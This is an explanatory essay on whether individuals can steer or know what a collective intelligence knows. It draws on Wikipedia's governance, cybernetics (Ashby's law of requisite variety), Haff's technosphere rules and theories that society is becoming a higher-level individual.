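# Whether individuals can control or access a collective intelligence of networked human minds

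## What control, access and collective intelligence mean

Collective intelligence is the capacity of a group of interacting agents to solve problems or make decisions in ways its members could not manage separately. Ant colonies show it when they find the shortest path to food. People show it in markets, courts and research communities and, more recently, in worldwide computer networks. Some writers expect these networks to become an intelligence in their own right. If they are even partly right, it matters whether a single person within that intelligence could control or access it. Control here means being able to steer it, and access means being able to know what it knows.

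The English edition of Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia, has more than seven million articles, and anyone can edit nearly all of them. Under Wikipedia's policy *Ownership of content*, people who post text cannot stop others from changing it, even if they are experts, started the article or are its subject. Steven Pruitt, the site's most prolific editor, had made more than 6.7 million edits by January 2026. That is under one percent of a total that passed a billion in 2021, and it gives him no right to the last word on any page. When Jimmy Wales, who co-founded the site, thought its entry on the Gaza genocide fell short of neutrality, he posted a comment saying so, according to Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias*. Wales has more influence than most editors because his comments make the news, but that influence still depends on other editors agreeing with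 him.

Editors can do much more when they act together. On 20 March 2026, they adopted a policy that forbids using large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, to write or rewrite articles, with a few exceptions, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Earlier, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, had paused a trial of AI-generated summaries at the top of articles after an overwhelmingly hostile reaction from editors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*. The group that acts can be small. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, counts just over 40 editors in the discussion behind the new rule, on a site where some 30,000 people make more than five edits a month. Wikipedia's consensus policy requires neither unanimity nor a vote, so in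 practice the editors who take part in a discussion decide for the rest.

### Collective intelligence and three kinds of network

Krause (2026), in *Collective Intelligence*, sets three conditions for collective intelligence. Members must gather information at least partly independently, they must process it through social interaction, and the result must solve a cognitive problem in a way that an isolated individual could not. His best-known human example is Francis Galton's 1907 study, in which the median of about 800 independent guesses at the weight of an ox came within one percent of the true figure. The study fits these conditions a little awkwardly, since the guessers did not need to confer and Galton combined the guesses himself, but it shows how much information a crowd can hold even when hardly any of its members has it.

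Krause also lists decentralisation among the typical features of collective intelligence, meaning that no single member "has global control or complete information". Treating this as part of the definition would settle the questions of control and access without looking at any cases. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, a research group that helped to found the field, uses a looser definition. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve a goal and counts tribes, corporations, nation states and markets as collectives that have it. Some corporations and states have very powerful leaders. The looser definition is better for asking what an individual can do, because the answer then depends on evidence.

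Human minds can form such collectives through at least three kinds of connection, and arguments that hold for one often fail for another. The oldest is language and the institutions people build on it, such as markets and courts. Minds connected this way exchange only what people say, write, pay or do, and a listener can always stop listening.

Platforms that include machines are newer. Wikipedia is one, since its software stores the record editors use to coordinate, and automated accounts edit alongside people. The MIT center counts computers as possible members of a collective, on a par with human minds. Krause is more cautious about language models. He thinks they can help a group pool knowledge, work across languages and find consensus, but could also create an illusion of consensus and make members' contributions more alike. Members of such a network see the rest of it largely through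 its software.

The third kind is a direct link between brains. A brain-to-brain interface is a device that reads signals from one brain and delivers them to another without speech or movement. The idea of a society built on such links is older than the devices. According to Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a history of the subject, the Russian-American computer scientist Valentin Turchin predicted in 1977 that people would merge into a global "superbeing" by connecting their nervous systems.

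### Control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who warn of losing control to AI seldom define control. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. A goal that would come about anyway does not count, so humanity does not control the sunrise. A goal reached by luck, such as winning a lottery, does not count either.

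To be in control, on this account, a person must be able to set and reset goals and must run a continuing loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They also need enough distinct responses to match the disturbances they have to counter, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. If other people do part of the work, their goals must be sufficiently in line with those of the person in control. Chin and colleagues illustrate this last condition with a delivery company that sets the routes and schedules, while each driver decides how to drive the route and hand over the parcels. Both are in control, at different levels, so it makes little sense to ask who controls the deliveries without specifying which decisions.

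Chin and colleagues discuss two social theorists who reject such a broad notion of control, Watson and Brezovec (2025). In their view, control is a fantasy because outsiders can only perturb a social system, never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternatives these critics recommend, such as watching how a system operates and shaping the conditions around it, are very close to what they mean by control. The reply seems right, but if shaping conditions counts as control, then nearly everyone has a little control over something, and the remaining disagreement is about how much they have and how reliable it is.

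A member's power over a collective can be divided into setting goals, steering, vetoing and leaving. A Wikipedia editor can steer an article for as long as other editors let the change stand. Each of the site's roughly 800 administrators has something close to a veto over parts of it, because they can lock or delete pages and block users, although other administrators can reverse these actions. None of them can set goals for the whole site alone. Anyone can leave, but leaving mostly gives people control over their own time. The English edition kept growing even as its number of regular editors fell from about 50,000 in 2007 to about 30,000 at the start of 2014.

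Individual control is one person's power to set, change or stop what a collective does. Joint control is the same power held by many people acting together, for example through votes, courts or contracts. The rule on machine-written text is evidence that editors have joint control over Wikipedia, but not that any one editor has individual control.

The two are easiest to confuse when the collective is humanity. Chin and colleagues write that humanity as a whole has "no defined locus of authority". Nobody has written down its objectives or deliberately built it a control loop, and any goals it has grow out of culture, markets and competition among ideas. Yet they also give an example of the loop working at that scale. People detected that industrial chemicals called CFCs were thinning the ozone layer and agreed to ban them, and the layer is gradually recovering. These claims are consistent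 if we read the ozone case as joint control by governments, whose agreement covered most of the world. A citizen who wanted the ozone layer restored could not have achieved it alone, and there was no authority over humanity as a whole to ask.

### Access

Access is a member's ability to retrieve, understand or experience what the collective represents. Anyone with a connection can retrieve Wikipedia's articles on advanced mathematics, but far fewer people can understand them. Experiencing would mean having the collective's thoughts, if it has any, the way a person has their own. In a 1935 passage that Heylighen quotes, Paul Otlet, the Belgian founder of documentation science, distinguished retrieval from experience. He imagined a machine that would let anyone call up any part of the world's record on a screen from an armchair. He ranked this below a more complete state, in which a person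 would become part of an omniscient being and so need no documents.

Individual members may be unable to retrieve some of what a collective represents. Krause describes experiments on fish that prefer the dark. Each fish senses only the light at its own position and doesn't have to work out which way the darkness lies, but the shoal moves towards it, and larger shoals do so better. The direction exists in the movement of the group, which a scientist can observe by filming the tank from above, but probably none of the fish could identify it.

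A person can have control over a collective intelligence without having access to it. For example, an administrator who knows no mathematics can lock Wikipedia's article on algebraic topology without understanding it, because a veto requires so little knowledge. Steering requires more, since the loop that Chin and colleagues describe begins with sensing, and someone who cannot tell what a collective is doing cannot reliably bring it to a chosen goal.

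Access without control is more common. Anyone who read Galton's paper, including the people who had guessed, could learn the crowd's estimate of the ox's weight, but hardly any of them could have changed it. Galton used the median, which is the middle value when all the guesses are put in order, so one person changing a guess could move the result by at most one place in that order, however extreme the new guess. If he had used the mean of 800 guesses, the same person could have raised it by ten pounds by guessing 8,000 pounds higher. An individual's control therefore depends on the rule for combining contributions as well as the size of the crowd.

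### Society as a body

Comparisons between a society and a living body go back at least to Aristotle, according to Heylighen, and have often been used to argue about who should obey. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa pacified the plebeians by arguing that hands which rebel against the other organs destroy the whole body. Herbert Spencer made the comparison systematic in his *Principles of Sociology* (1876–96). He wrote that a society, like an organism, grows, becomes more complex as it grows, has increasingly interdependent parts, and far outlives its units. But he thought the comparison failed for consciousness, because an animal's is concentrated in a small part of its body, whereas a society's is "diffused throughout the aggregate". On that view, there would be no higher experience for a member to access. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a paleontologist and Jesuit priest, did expect such an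 experience, a "super-consciousness" that would form as economic and psychic ties enclosed the earth. He also thought that every day made it "a little more impossible for us to act or think otherwise than collectively", so people would lose the option of leaving the shared mind. Heylighen objects that this line of thought never explains how or why the new level would arise.

Spencer and Teilhard both start from the single mind and ask whether a society could resemble it. Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues (2023), in *All intelligence is collective intelligence*, argue that a single mind is itself a collective. A brain consists of neurons that interact, compete and settle on a response, and it differs from an ant colony mainly in how interdependent its parts have become. They see a continuum between individuals and collectives, and point to slime moulds, which live as separate cells but at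 times gather into something like one organism, in which many cells do not reproduce. On their view, collective intelligence needs only a group of individuals, a way for them to interact, self-organisation that results from the interaction, and behaviour that is adaptive for the group.

If that is right, nobody can dismiss a networked intelligence on the ground that only single things think. The argument is less reassuring for the members, because its requirements are so undemanding that migrating locusts meet them. In some swarms, the insects may keep moving because each is trying to eat its neighbours and avoid being eaten, yet the swarm still reaches better feeding grounds. The argument also doesn't show that the parts of an intelligent whole have any control over it or access to what it knows, and neurons presumably have neither.

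Writers on the human case take four main views. The geoscientist Peter Haff, who named the worldwide system of people, institutions and technical artefacts the "technosphere", holds that its parts cannot control it because it is so large. Some evolutionary biologists think that society, perhaps together with its machines, could become a higher-level individual, much as independent cells once became animals. People would then be in the position of the cells. Heylighen and other cyberneticists describe a global brain made up of all people and their information technology, and expect it to give individuals more freedom. Philosophers of group agency accept that an organised group can be an agent with its own judgements and goals. They hold that people can jointly control it through institutions, the rules that change what members gain or lose by their actions.

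## The view that a large system cannot be controlled by its parts

Haff's view is the most general of the four because it relies only on a system's size and organisation, so it would hold for a large system whether or not that system thinks. In *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (*The Anthropocene Review*, 2014), Haff counts power grids, transport networks, governments, cities and farms as parts of the technosphere, along with office memos, religious institutions and people. He describes the technosphere's function as finding energy, mostly from fossil fuels, and using it to keep itself and its parts going. He calls the technosphere autonomous, meaning that people can influence it but it tends to resist whatever would compromise this function.

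Haff thinks the technosphere, which nobody designed, escaped human control when separate technologies joined into a global network, and that almost everyone now depends on it. He estimates the world's population before technology at perhaps 10 million, compared with 7.2 billion in 2014, and infers that about 999 in every 1,000 people owe their existence to technological systems. In *Technosphere*, Haff (2023) says it has an intrinsic purpose, its own survival, but adds that this implies neither consciousness nor intention. It might still count as intelligent under the MIT center's loose definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve a goal.

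Haff acknowledges earlier works, including Jacques Ellul's *The Technological Society* and Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology*, that discussed technology's independence from its makers in social and political terms. He aims to give the idea a physical basis.

### Haff's six rules

Haff starts from coarse-graining, physicists' method of describing a system at a chosen level of detail while ignoring anything smaller. An engineer who times traffic lights must consider individual cars, but one who studies regional traffic can work with the density of cars on the road. Everything outside a given system can then be classed as much smaller than it, about the same size or much larger. For a person, blood cells and transistors are much smaller, other people and cars are about the same size, and cities and oceans are much larger.

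Under the rule of inaccessibility, a large system cannot directly affect an individual, because anything it did at its own scale would also affect many neighbouring things, just as a hand that reaches for one cell of a leaf picks up the whole leaf. The system has to work through intermediaries of the person's own size, as when an insurance company cancels a customer's policy by sending a letter. Haff thinks people pay attention to the letter, the salesman or the police officer, and so overlook the larger system behind them.

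The rule of impotence states that most people cannot significantly influence a large system. A bureaucracy seldom changes a policy because one person complains, and an accident closes a highway only briefly. Haff argues that a system must be insensitive to the typical individual to remain stable, because if it responded strongly to each of its parts, it would behave randomly and stop functioning.

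Under the rule of reciprocity, a person can interact directly only with systems of their own size, so a commuter can argue with a bus driver but not with the transport network. Haff derives this rule from inaccessibility and impotence, and from the fact that things of similar size can affect one another. Because reciprocity also implies both of those rules, he notes that the six rules logically reduce to four. He also uses reciprocity to explain why people believe they are in charge. The technology they handle directly, such as cars and phones, mostly does what they want, and they assume the same is true of technology as a whole. In Hörl and Haff's published conversation, Haff grants that people control technology locally, but compares them to molecules that a wave carries along.

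Haff's rule of reciprocity applies only to direct influence. Haff accepts that influence can pass between things of very different sizes through a chain of intermediaries, as when someone moves a single transistor using a microscope with a mechanical arm. Nearly all control over large things is indirect in this way. A general, for example, can order an army to retreat without ever meeting most of its soldiers. The rule therefore describes how a person would have to control a large system, but does not show that they cannot.

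The rule of control, which is more restrictive, holds that a person cannot control a technological system that has more behaviours than they do. Drivers can control a car because its designers let them operate thousands of parts with a wheel and a few pedals. Haff's own example is a naval ship, whose designers suppress as many unwanted movements as they can and give the captain clear lines of command. The technosphere has no such controls because nobody designed it, and he concludes that it cannot have an overall leader.

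The rule of performance is that most people must do at least some things that keep the technosphere running, such as holding a job or paying taxes. The rule of provision is that the technosphere must supply what people need to do this, such as the food and clean water that reach a city every day. The two can reinforce each other. The spread of smartphones, for instance, created a market for apps, which gave people new things to make and buy.

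These last two rules explain why so few people leave. A few become hermits, but most of the billions now alive could not eat without fertiliser, farm machinery and long-distance transport. An editor who leaves Wikipedia loses very little by comparison. If Haff is right, most people have lost the power to leave the technosphere. This doesn't settle whether anyone can steer it, since a crew that cannot leave in mid-ocean can still steer the ship.

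### Ashby's law

The rule of control is the only one of the six supported by a mathematical theorem. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, presents the theorem as a game played on a table of outcomes. A source of disturbances picks a row, then a regulator sees the row and picks a column, which stands for a response. The outcome is the entry where the row and column meet. The regulator tries to allow as few different outcomes as possible, ideally a single good one. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always gave the same response, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome.

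Suppose there are 64 possible disturbances and the regulator has 4 responses. Under Ashby's assumption, each response can turn at most one disturbance into any given outcome. With 4 responses, the regulator can therefore bring at most 4 disturbances to the same outcome. Dealing with all 64 must leave at least 64 ÷ 4 = 16 different outcomes. If we measure variety in bits, where each bit is a choice between two options, the division becomes a subtraction:

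V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Sixty-four disturbances have 6 bits of variety and four responses have 2, so at least 4 bits, or 16 outcomes, remain. To hold the outcome constant, the regulator would need at least 64 responses. Even 64 might not be enough, because the target outcome may not appear in every row.

Ashby points out that no experiment or invention could overturn this law, because it concerns the ways a table can be filled in. But the claim that a real situation fits the table can be wrong.

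Where it does fit, a single person is soon overwhelmed. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers send him reports for eight hours a day, each at 60 letters a minute and 2 bits a letter. Together they can send 576,000 bits a day, while the enemy's variety is ten million. Even if the general knew everything the enemy was doing, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day, less than 4 percent of what he would need to counter every move. Ashby applies the same reasoning to Hitler and writes that his control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he adds that this must still be tested in the future.

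Haff states Ashby's law as a requirement that a controller have at least as many effective responses as there are disturbances. In his 2023 chapter, he argues that the technosphere has kept running worldwide for years without people understanding its dynamics, which suggests it has more modes of behaviour than any human controllers know about or could regulate. This inference is plausible, but nobody has counted either the behaviours or the responses. Ashby's law also compares a controller's responses only with the disturbances that threaten a particular goal, not with everything the system can do. Larger systems usually face a greater variety of disturbances, and Ashby thinks this variety, rather than size itself, is usually what makes them hard to regulate.

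### How much variety a controller needs

A thermostat that can only switch a heater on or off can keep a room comfortable despite draughts, open doors and changes in the weather. It reacts only after the temperature has begun to change, so small errors occur, but correcting them prevents large ones. Two responses are enough because the goal is coarse. Many different disturbances call for the same response, regardless of which door was open or how the warm air is distributed.

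Ashby's assumption fails in such cases, and he gives a version of the law for them. If each outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum falls by a further log k. Suppose the 64 disturbances fall into four groups of 16, and one response handles every disturbance in a group. Then k is 16, log k is 4 bits, and the minimum becomes 6 − 4 − 2 = 0 bits. Four responses can now hold the outcome constant, where before they left at least 16 outcomes.

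Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, extend the law to systems described at several levels of detail. A system must be at least as complex as the relevant part of its environment at each scale, but this does not guarantee success. An earlier paper, *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014), gives the example of raindrops hitting a surface. A large structure need not respond to each drop, but it must respond to large-scale changes or perish, and a coarse description of those changes may be enough.

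This makes the rule of control much less of an obstacle to someone who wants to change one large quantity, such as the world's output of a polluting gas. They don't need a separate response for every factory. But another condition in the same work is that large-scale changes need large-scale responses. A citizen may know exactly which quantity to reduce but have no means of reducing it. The rule of impotence stands in their way, because they have too little power rather than too few responses.

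A controller also needs less variety when the system absorbs disturbances by itself, which cyberneticists call buffering. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a Principia Cybernetica Web entry by Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, subtracts a separate term for buffering. Heylighen and Joslyn warn that the popular strong version of the law, in which the controller's variety must always equal or exceed that of the disturbances, "does not hold in general". Haff uses this strong version. Their counterexample is a bacterium that has only two actions, moving at random more quickly or less quickly, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

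Technological networks absorb many disturbances too. In *Taking on the Technosphere*, a debate about Haff's idea in Technosphere Magazine, one speaker defends him by observing that when part of a power grid fails, a swarm of people and machines immediately gets it working again. An energy minister therefore doesn't have to direct the repairs, but if the minister wanted to close part of the grid, much of that activity would work against the plan. Absorbing disturbances makes a system easier to maintain and may make it harder to redirect, which is close to what Haff means when he says the technosphere resists interference.

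### Delegating the work of control

People can also regulate more than they could handle in person by building something to do it for them. Ashby imagines a water bath that a draught, sunshine or a cold object may disturb at any moment. If 400 disturbances occur in a year, they can come in 3<sup>400</sup> sequences, and a plan that treated each sequence separately would need at least as many responses. A machine with only three responses, one for each kind of disturbance, can handle every sequence without further help from its builder. Ashby thought a sociologist might look for an organisation that regulates society in a similar way, and the philosophers of group agency give institutions this role.

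He also distinguishes the controller, who chooses the target, from the regulator that reaches it. If the regulator works perfectly and obeys, the controller has complete control over the outcome just by choosing the target. The general in the exercise could therefore leave the ten million bits to his officers and decide only which city to defend. This makes "1 man-power" a poor measure of a dictator's control, because it covers only what he could regulate in person and leaves out what obedient officials do to reach his goals.

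Control through delegation depends on how far the delegates obey, which is why Chin and colleagues make aligned goals a condition of delegating. A ruler whose officials pursue their own goals can control little more than he could alone. Ashby's law rules out detailed control by a person working alone, but to show that nobody can control a society in any respect, Haff would also need to show that delegation on that scale always fails.

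### Whether "most people" means everyone

The rule of impotence applies to most people, but Haff names several exceptions. He calls Steve Jobs and Xi Jinping cooperative leaders, who support the function of the systems they lead. Nelson Mandela and Mahatma Gandhi are adversarial leaders, who opposed an important part of how a system worked and changed it. He thinks all of them have large effects but are not in control. In his view, a successful chief executive or president mainly helps the system do what it needs to survive. An adversarial leader depends on a cascade, in which one person's action spreads through many others. A cascade needs strong connections between people. These may form under widespread pressure, such as political repression, but no leader can create them on demand.

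The claim about cooperative leaders is hard to test. If we count whatever a successful leader does as something the system needed, no leader's success could be evidence against the claim. A fair test would have to compare what a group does when the same person pursues different goals, which is roughly how experiments on steering groups work.

The account of cascades is more informative, since it implies that one person's influence will be large only occasionally and under particular conditions. Influence is also different from control. In 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into a tree, and the failure spread until 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. The tree had an enormous effect on the grid without controlling it. Unlike the tree, a person who sets off a political cascade has a goal, but they are in control only if they can reliably steer events to that goal.

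Coarse-graining cannot show that influential individuals don't exist, because it leaves out the differences between individuals. A map of traffic density would not show that one of the cars belonged to a police officer who was about to close the road. The rule also has little bearing on people who act together. Haff justifies it by arguing that a system must withstand the essentially random behaviour of its parts. That gives us no reason to think it would withstand coordinated action by a million people.

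### Objections and Haff's reply

Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017) focus on people acting together in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, and they think Haff takes an extreme position. They separate the influence of individuals on social structures, such as states and bureaucracies, from the influence of those structures on technology. They call the second influence macro-agency, and stress that it arises from individuals and does not express an independent will. Haff, they argue, mostly compares the individual directly with the technology and neglects the social structures in between. In the terms used here, he treats an argument against individual control as an argument against joint control.

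Their examples are the worldwide ban on CFCs and Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power, where policy turned away from a large-scale technology. They also object that Haff leaves out people's ability to think about their situation and change what they do. Theories about society can change the behaviour they describe, which sometimes makes the theories true or false. For example, if enough people believed that nobody could control technology, fewer might try.

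The two examples are good evidence that what people want affects how technology develops. They are weaker evidence against Haff's more careful claim that the technosphere resists changes that would compromise its function, because refrigerators can run on other chemicals and power stations on other fuels. A harder test is whether people can jointly restrict the energy supply on which the rest of the technosphere depends. Donges and colleagues offer Germany's energy transition, plans to cut carbon emissions after the 2015 Paris agreement and the campaign to divest from fossil fuels as arguable cases, but they accept that rapid change is difficult because investors want to recover the cost of existing fossil-fuel plants.

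Haff replies that attention to physical necessity defines the possible scope of humanitarian principles and identifies limits on the goals people can achieve. His critics had complained that if he were right, efforts to meet the United Nations' sustainable development goals would be futile. His reply answers that complaint, since an unwelcome claim can still be true, but it doesn't answer their examples. "Physical necessity" is also too strong a description of his rules. According to his own 2014 paper, they come more from qualitative observation than from precise experiments and are more open to revision than the laws of physics.

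The same chapter leaves some room for joint control. Haff tells people to abandon the idea of controlling the technosphere, but he also suggests a compromise in which they would support rising energy use while more of the energy went to areas such as medicine or removing carbon from the air. Redirecting energy is a form of steering, and governments and companies would presumably have to do it, so his proposal makes more sense as limiting joint control than as denying it.

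Other critics think Haff's physical description hides who holds power. Discard Studies' *Anthropocene Adjustments* (2016) objects that he depoliticizes human labour by treating it as a kind of metabolism. Neel, in *The Sociosphere*, calls his theory of technology almost entirely asocial. Critics can also cite Winner, whom Haff counts as a forerunner. Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) discusses the idea that machines can embody specific forms of power and authority. If they do, a statement about what "most humans" can influence may combine people who give orders with people who must follow them.

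Not all of these critics think that somebody is in charge. technosphere.blog's *Does the technosphere exist?* (2025) accepts that the technosphere is autonomous but attributes this to capitalism, and says that capitalists do not control capitalism either. If so, a rich owner might have far more power than an employee and still be unable to change how the whole system works.

Renn, a historian of science, is more hopeful in *Metamorphosis of the technosphere*. He agrees with Haff that unequal power makes it hard for most people to influence large systems, and that technology often has uncontrollable consequences. But he points out that the structures that sustain such a system can change gradually or break down, and he thinks people can shape what replaces them if they understand the system better. He also warns against "subject swapping", which means treating a larger power, such as fate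 or nature, as the one that acts. Saying that the technosphere wants more energy risks this mistake, because some of that demand comes from identifiable companies and governments, whose decisions other people can try to change.

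## The view that society is becoming a higher-level individual, and the case against it

Unlike Haff, some evolutionary biologists think society may be turning into a higher-level individual, a whole that formed from independent organisms and that natural selection acts on as a unit. Animals are such individuals, and ant colonies arguably are too. If people are becoming parts of one, they might end up with as little control over society as a cell has over an animal.

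When smaller units combine into a higher-level individual, biologists call it an evolutionary transition in individuality. Okasha (2022), in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, defines it as a change in which units that could reproduce on their own become able to do so only as part of a larger whole. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described this change in 1995. The units may be close relatives that stay together, like the cells of an animal, or unrelated, like the two microbes that formed the first complex cell when one came to live inside the other. Paul Rainey has suggested that people and AI systems might one day combine in a similar way.

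### How single cells became organisms

Davison and Michod (2023), in *Steps to individuality in biology and culture*, explain the steps using the volvocine green algae, a freshwater family. Some species live as single cells, others live as colonies with specialised cells, and species at several of the stages in between still exist. Animals evolved through broadly the same steps.

The cells must first form groups. The alga *Chlamydomonas* normally lives alone, but when predators are present it can form clumps too big for some of them to eat. In the more complex species, the daughter cells always stay together after division. A single gene can account for much of this difference. When researchers moved a gene called RB from a multicellular species into *Chlamydomonas*, it routinely formed groups.

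Living in a group creates opportunities to cheat. A colony swims because its cells beat their flagella (whip-like tails) together, but a cell with flagella divides more slowly or not at all. A mutant cell that divided instead of swimming would leave more descendants within the colony but make the colony swim less well, much as cancer cells multiply and harm the animal they are part of.

A group can become an individual only if something suppresses this conflict. The algae's most important safeguard is probably that each colony grows from one cell. Its cells are therefore almost genetically identical, so a cell that helps its neighbours helps copies of its own genes. An animal gets the same benefit from starting as a fertilised egg. The algae's genes also limit how many cells a colony can have, which reduces what a cheating cell could gain.

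Division of labour comes next, and it starts with reproduction. In *Volvox*, the small cells swim and never reproduce, while a few larger ones reproduce and rely on the others to keep the colony moving. A swimming cell's genes can reach the next generation only if the colony reproduces. This is the loss of independent reproduction in Okasha's definition. Daughter colonies inherit the parent colony's arrangement of cells. Colonies with a better arrangement leave more daughter colonies, and from then on selection acts on the colony as a whole.

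The cells in a larger organism can also lose many of their parts. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, draws on his earlier finding that cells inside plants and animals have fewer kinds of parts than free-living single-celled organisms, a loss he calls the complexity drain. *Pedinella*, a planktonic single-celled organism, has two types of flagellum, tentacles and several kinds of internal compartment, because it has to feed, move and defend itself. A skin cell mainly has to hold on to its neighbours and shield the body, while the blood brings it food. Some blood cells have no large internal structures.

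McShea attributes this loss to selection, which he says generally favours removing whatever the parts no longer need. He points to similar losses elsewhere. Mitochondria, the structures that supply complex cells with energy, have lost many of the genes their free-living bacterial ancestors had, and some worker insects have no ovaries. A part that can no longer feed or reproduce on its own cannot easily go back to living alone, so a drain in humans would be a strong sign that society had become an individual to their detriment.

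### Twelve thousand years of larger societies

In *Human societal development*, Carmel (2023) asks whether human societies have changed as earlier transitions would lead us to expect. He and Ayelet Shavit had previously compared several transitions to multicellular life and to insect colonies. In all of them, the whole grew by orders of magnitude and its parts became more specialised. The parts also became inseparable early on, meaning they could no longer survive and complete their life cycle outside the whole, and this seemed to drive the rest of the process.

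Carmel applies the same three measures to the past 12,000 years. For each period he takes only the largest polity, whether a tribe, city-state, empire or nation, and notes when one first reaches a new order of magnitude. He measures specialisation by the number of distinct occupations. The table gives his main figures.

| Society | When | People | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer tribes | Before farming | Hundreds | 2–4 |
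| Uruk, in Mesopotamia | 5,800–5,100 years ago | About 90,000, including the surrounding land | More than 10 |
| Egypt | Unified about 5,100 years ago | 0.9 million at unification | More than 60 by about 3,900 years ago |
| Persian Empire | 2,500 years ago | 17–35 million | No figure |
| Roman Empire | About 2,000 years ago | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| Largest modern states | China by 1982 | Over 1 billion | Thousands (5,412 in a US government list) |

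World population growth explains only part of the growth of these societies. Krall (2023), in *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, puts the world's population at 6 to 10 million when farming began, so it has grown about a thousandfold since, while the largest polity has grown about ten-millionfold. Most of the increase in polity size must have come from people joining, or being forced into, ever larger units.

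Carmel could not measure inseparability. A few foragers or early farmers could sometimes leave and start again elsewhere, as Polynesians did when they settled Rapa Nui (Easter Island) in the twelfth or thirteenth century. A potter or clerk from Uruk would have lacked most of the skills a new society needed. Carmel therefore treats inseparability as nearly complete in every city-state, kingdom and nation since the first Mesopotamian cities. This is reasonable, but he infers inseparability mainly from the growth in specialisation, so it adds little independent evidence.

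Carmel's method also makes the growth of the largest polities look smoother than it was, because he records only new highs and leaves out declines. For about two thousand years after the Persian Empire, the largest polities fluctuated between 10 and 100 million people. Carmel takes the frequent collapse of states as a sign that the transition is at an early stage and that societies are still as fragile as primitive organisms, but a sceptic could equally take it as a sign that societies are not organisms.

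### Carmel's predictions

Carmel proposes that human society is undergoing a transition driven by social, cultural and technological change. He accepts that size, specialisation and inseparability could each increase for other reasons, so he offers four predictions that others could test. As societies become more complex, he expects that:

- they will regulate and control their members more;
- they will meet more of their members' basic needs, such as food, health and safety;
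- a larger share of conflicts between an individual and society will end in society's favour;
- population size will depend less on climate.

He expects control over members to fall only suddenly, for example when a society collapses or another takes it over.

Carmel suggests testing the prediction about control by counting new regulations per year, and the one about conflicts by surveying trials between the state and individuals. Neither would be a clean test, because a law that limits police powers would also count as a new regulation, and the share of trials a state wins depends partly on which cases it chooses to bring. It also matters that individuals can take the state to court and win, since a cell has no comparable way to challenge the animal it belongs to.

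People have long disagreed about whether complex societies empower their members, by protecting them from hunger, violence and ignorance, or steadily reduce their autonomy. The predictions about basic needs and control correspond to these two views. Carmel believes both may be right, because a more cohesive society could look after its members better while controlling them more tightly. Cells likewise gain protection when they become part of a body.

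### Culture in place of genes

Selection can shape societies only if something passes their traits on. Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, argue that culture does this and is probably driving human evolution. Their definition of culture includes learned knowledge, practices and skills, according to the University of Maine's *UMaine researchers* (2021), which also states that culture helps people adapt better and faster than genetics does. For instance, people who move somewhere cold can learn to make warm clothes before their first winter, while any genetic adaptation would take many generations.

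Waring and Wood think culture affects evolution mainly through organised groups and increasingly bypasses genetic evolution. They conclude that human evolution involves a transition in inheritance from genes to culture, which entails a transition in individuality from the genetic individual to the cultural group. A later paper, *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, describes the mechanism as a ratchet in which culture produces group-level adaptations, these strengthen the groups that use them, and this feedback moves most adaptive information from genes to culture.

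Even if culture has overtaken genes, it seems too strong to say that this "entails" the formation of a higher-level individual. Okasha recommends distinguishing changes in how information passes between generations from the formation of new individuals, and human culture shows why. Someone may learn a language from their parents, a recipe from a neighbour and a trade from strangers in another country. They depend on culture for all three, but no single group supplied them. If ideas move freely between groups, people can come to rely completely on culture without any particular group becoming a unit.

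Davison and Michod avoid this difficulty by treating traditions, as well as people, as parts of the new individual. They place the transition much earlier than Carmel does and focus on the change from simple stone tools to more refined handaxes, which first appeared about 1.7 million years ago. Eating large game required traditions for finding stone, making tools, obtaining carcasses and butchering them, and several of these would have been little use alone. Chimpanzees combine far fewer traditions. Some, for example, use a strong tool to open a termite mound and a more delicate one to extract the insects.

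Davison and Michod conclude that traditions and the early humans who carried them merged into a "bio-cultural individual", though they add that they are not cultural anthropologists and may have some of the processes wrong. They find that some traditions could hardly have persisted outside their group of traditions, but they do not think people count as dependent on a group just because leaving it makes life harder. So even if they are right, traditions are more like the cells of an organism than people are.

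### Krall's economic superorganism

Krall, an economist, thinks the emphasis on culture makes people overestimate their power to change course. In her account, the decisive event was the cultivation of grain, which began 10,000 to 12,000 years ago. Hunter-gatherers could each fend for themselves, and because they had to keep moving, their numbers stayed low. Farming at first added new tasks to the old ones, so people divided the work. Grain can be stored, and farmers could not predict the next harvest, so they grew as much as they could. The surplus fed people who did not farm, which allowed more division of labour and a larger population, and the larger population needed more grain.

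She calls the result an economic superorganism and says explicitly that she does not mean humans are a biological one, as some insects are. Yet she finds the same pattern of expansion and interdependence in the many species of ants and termites that grow fungi, although they have no culture in the human sense. From this she infers that agriculture has a logic of its own, which draws in any species social enough to take it up. Individual autonomy in material life shrinks or disappears. She sees global capitalism as an elaboration of the same system, so formidable that "we cannot seem to manage it or disengage from it".

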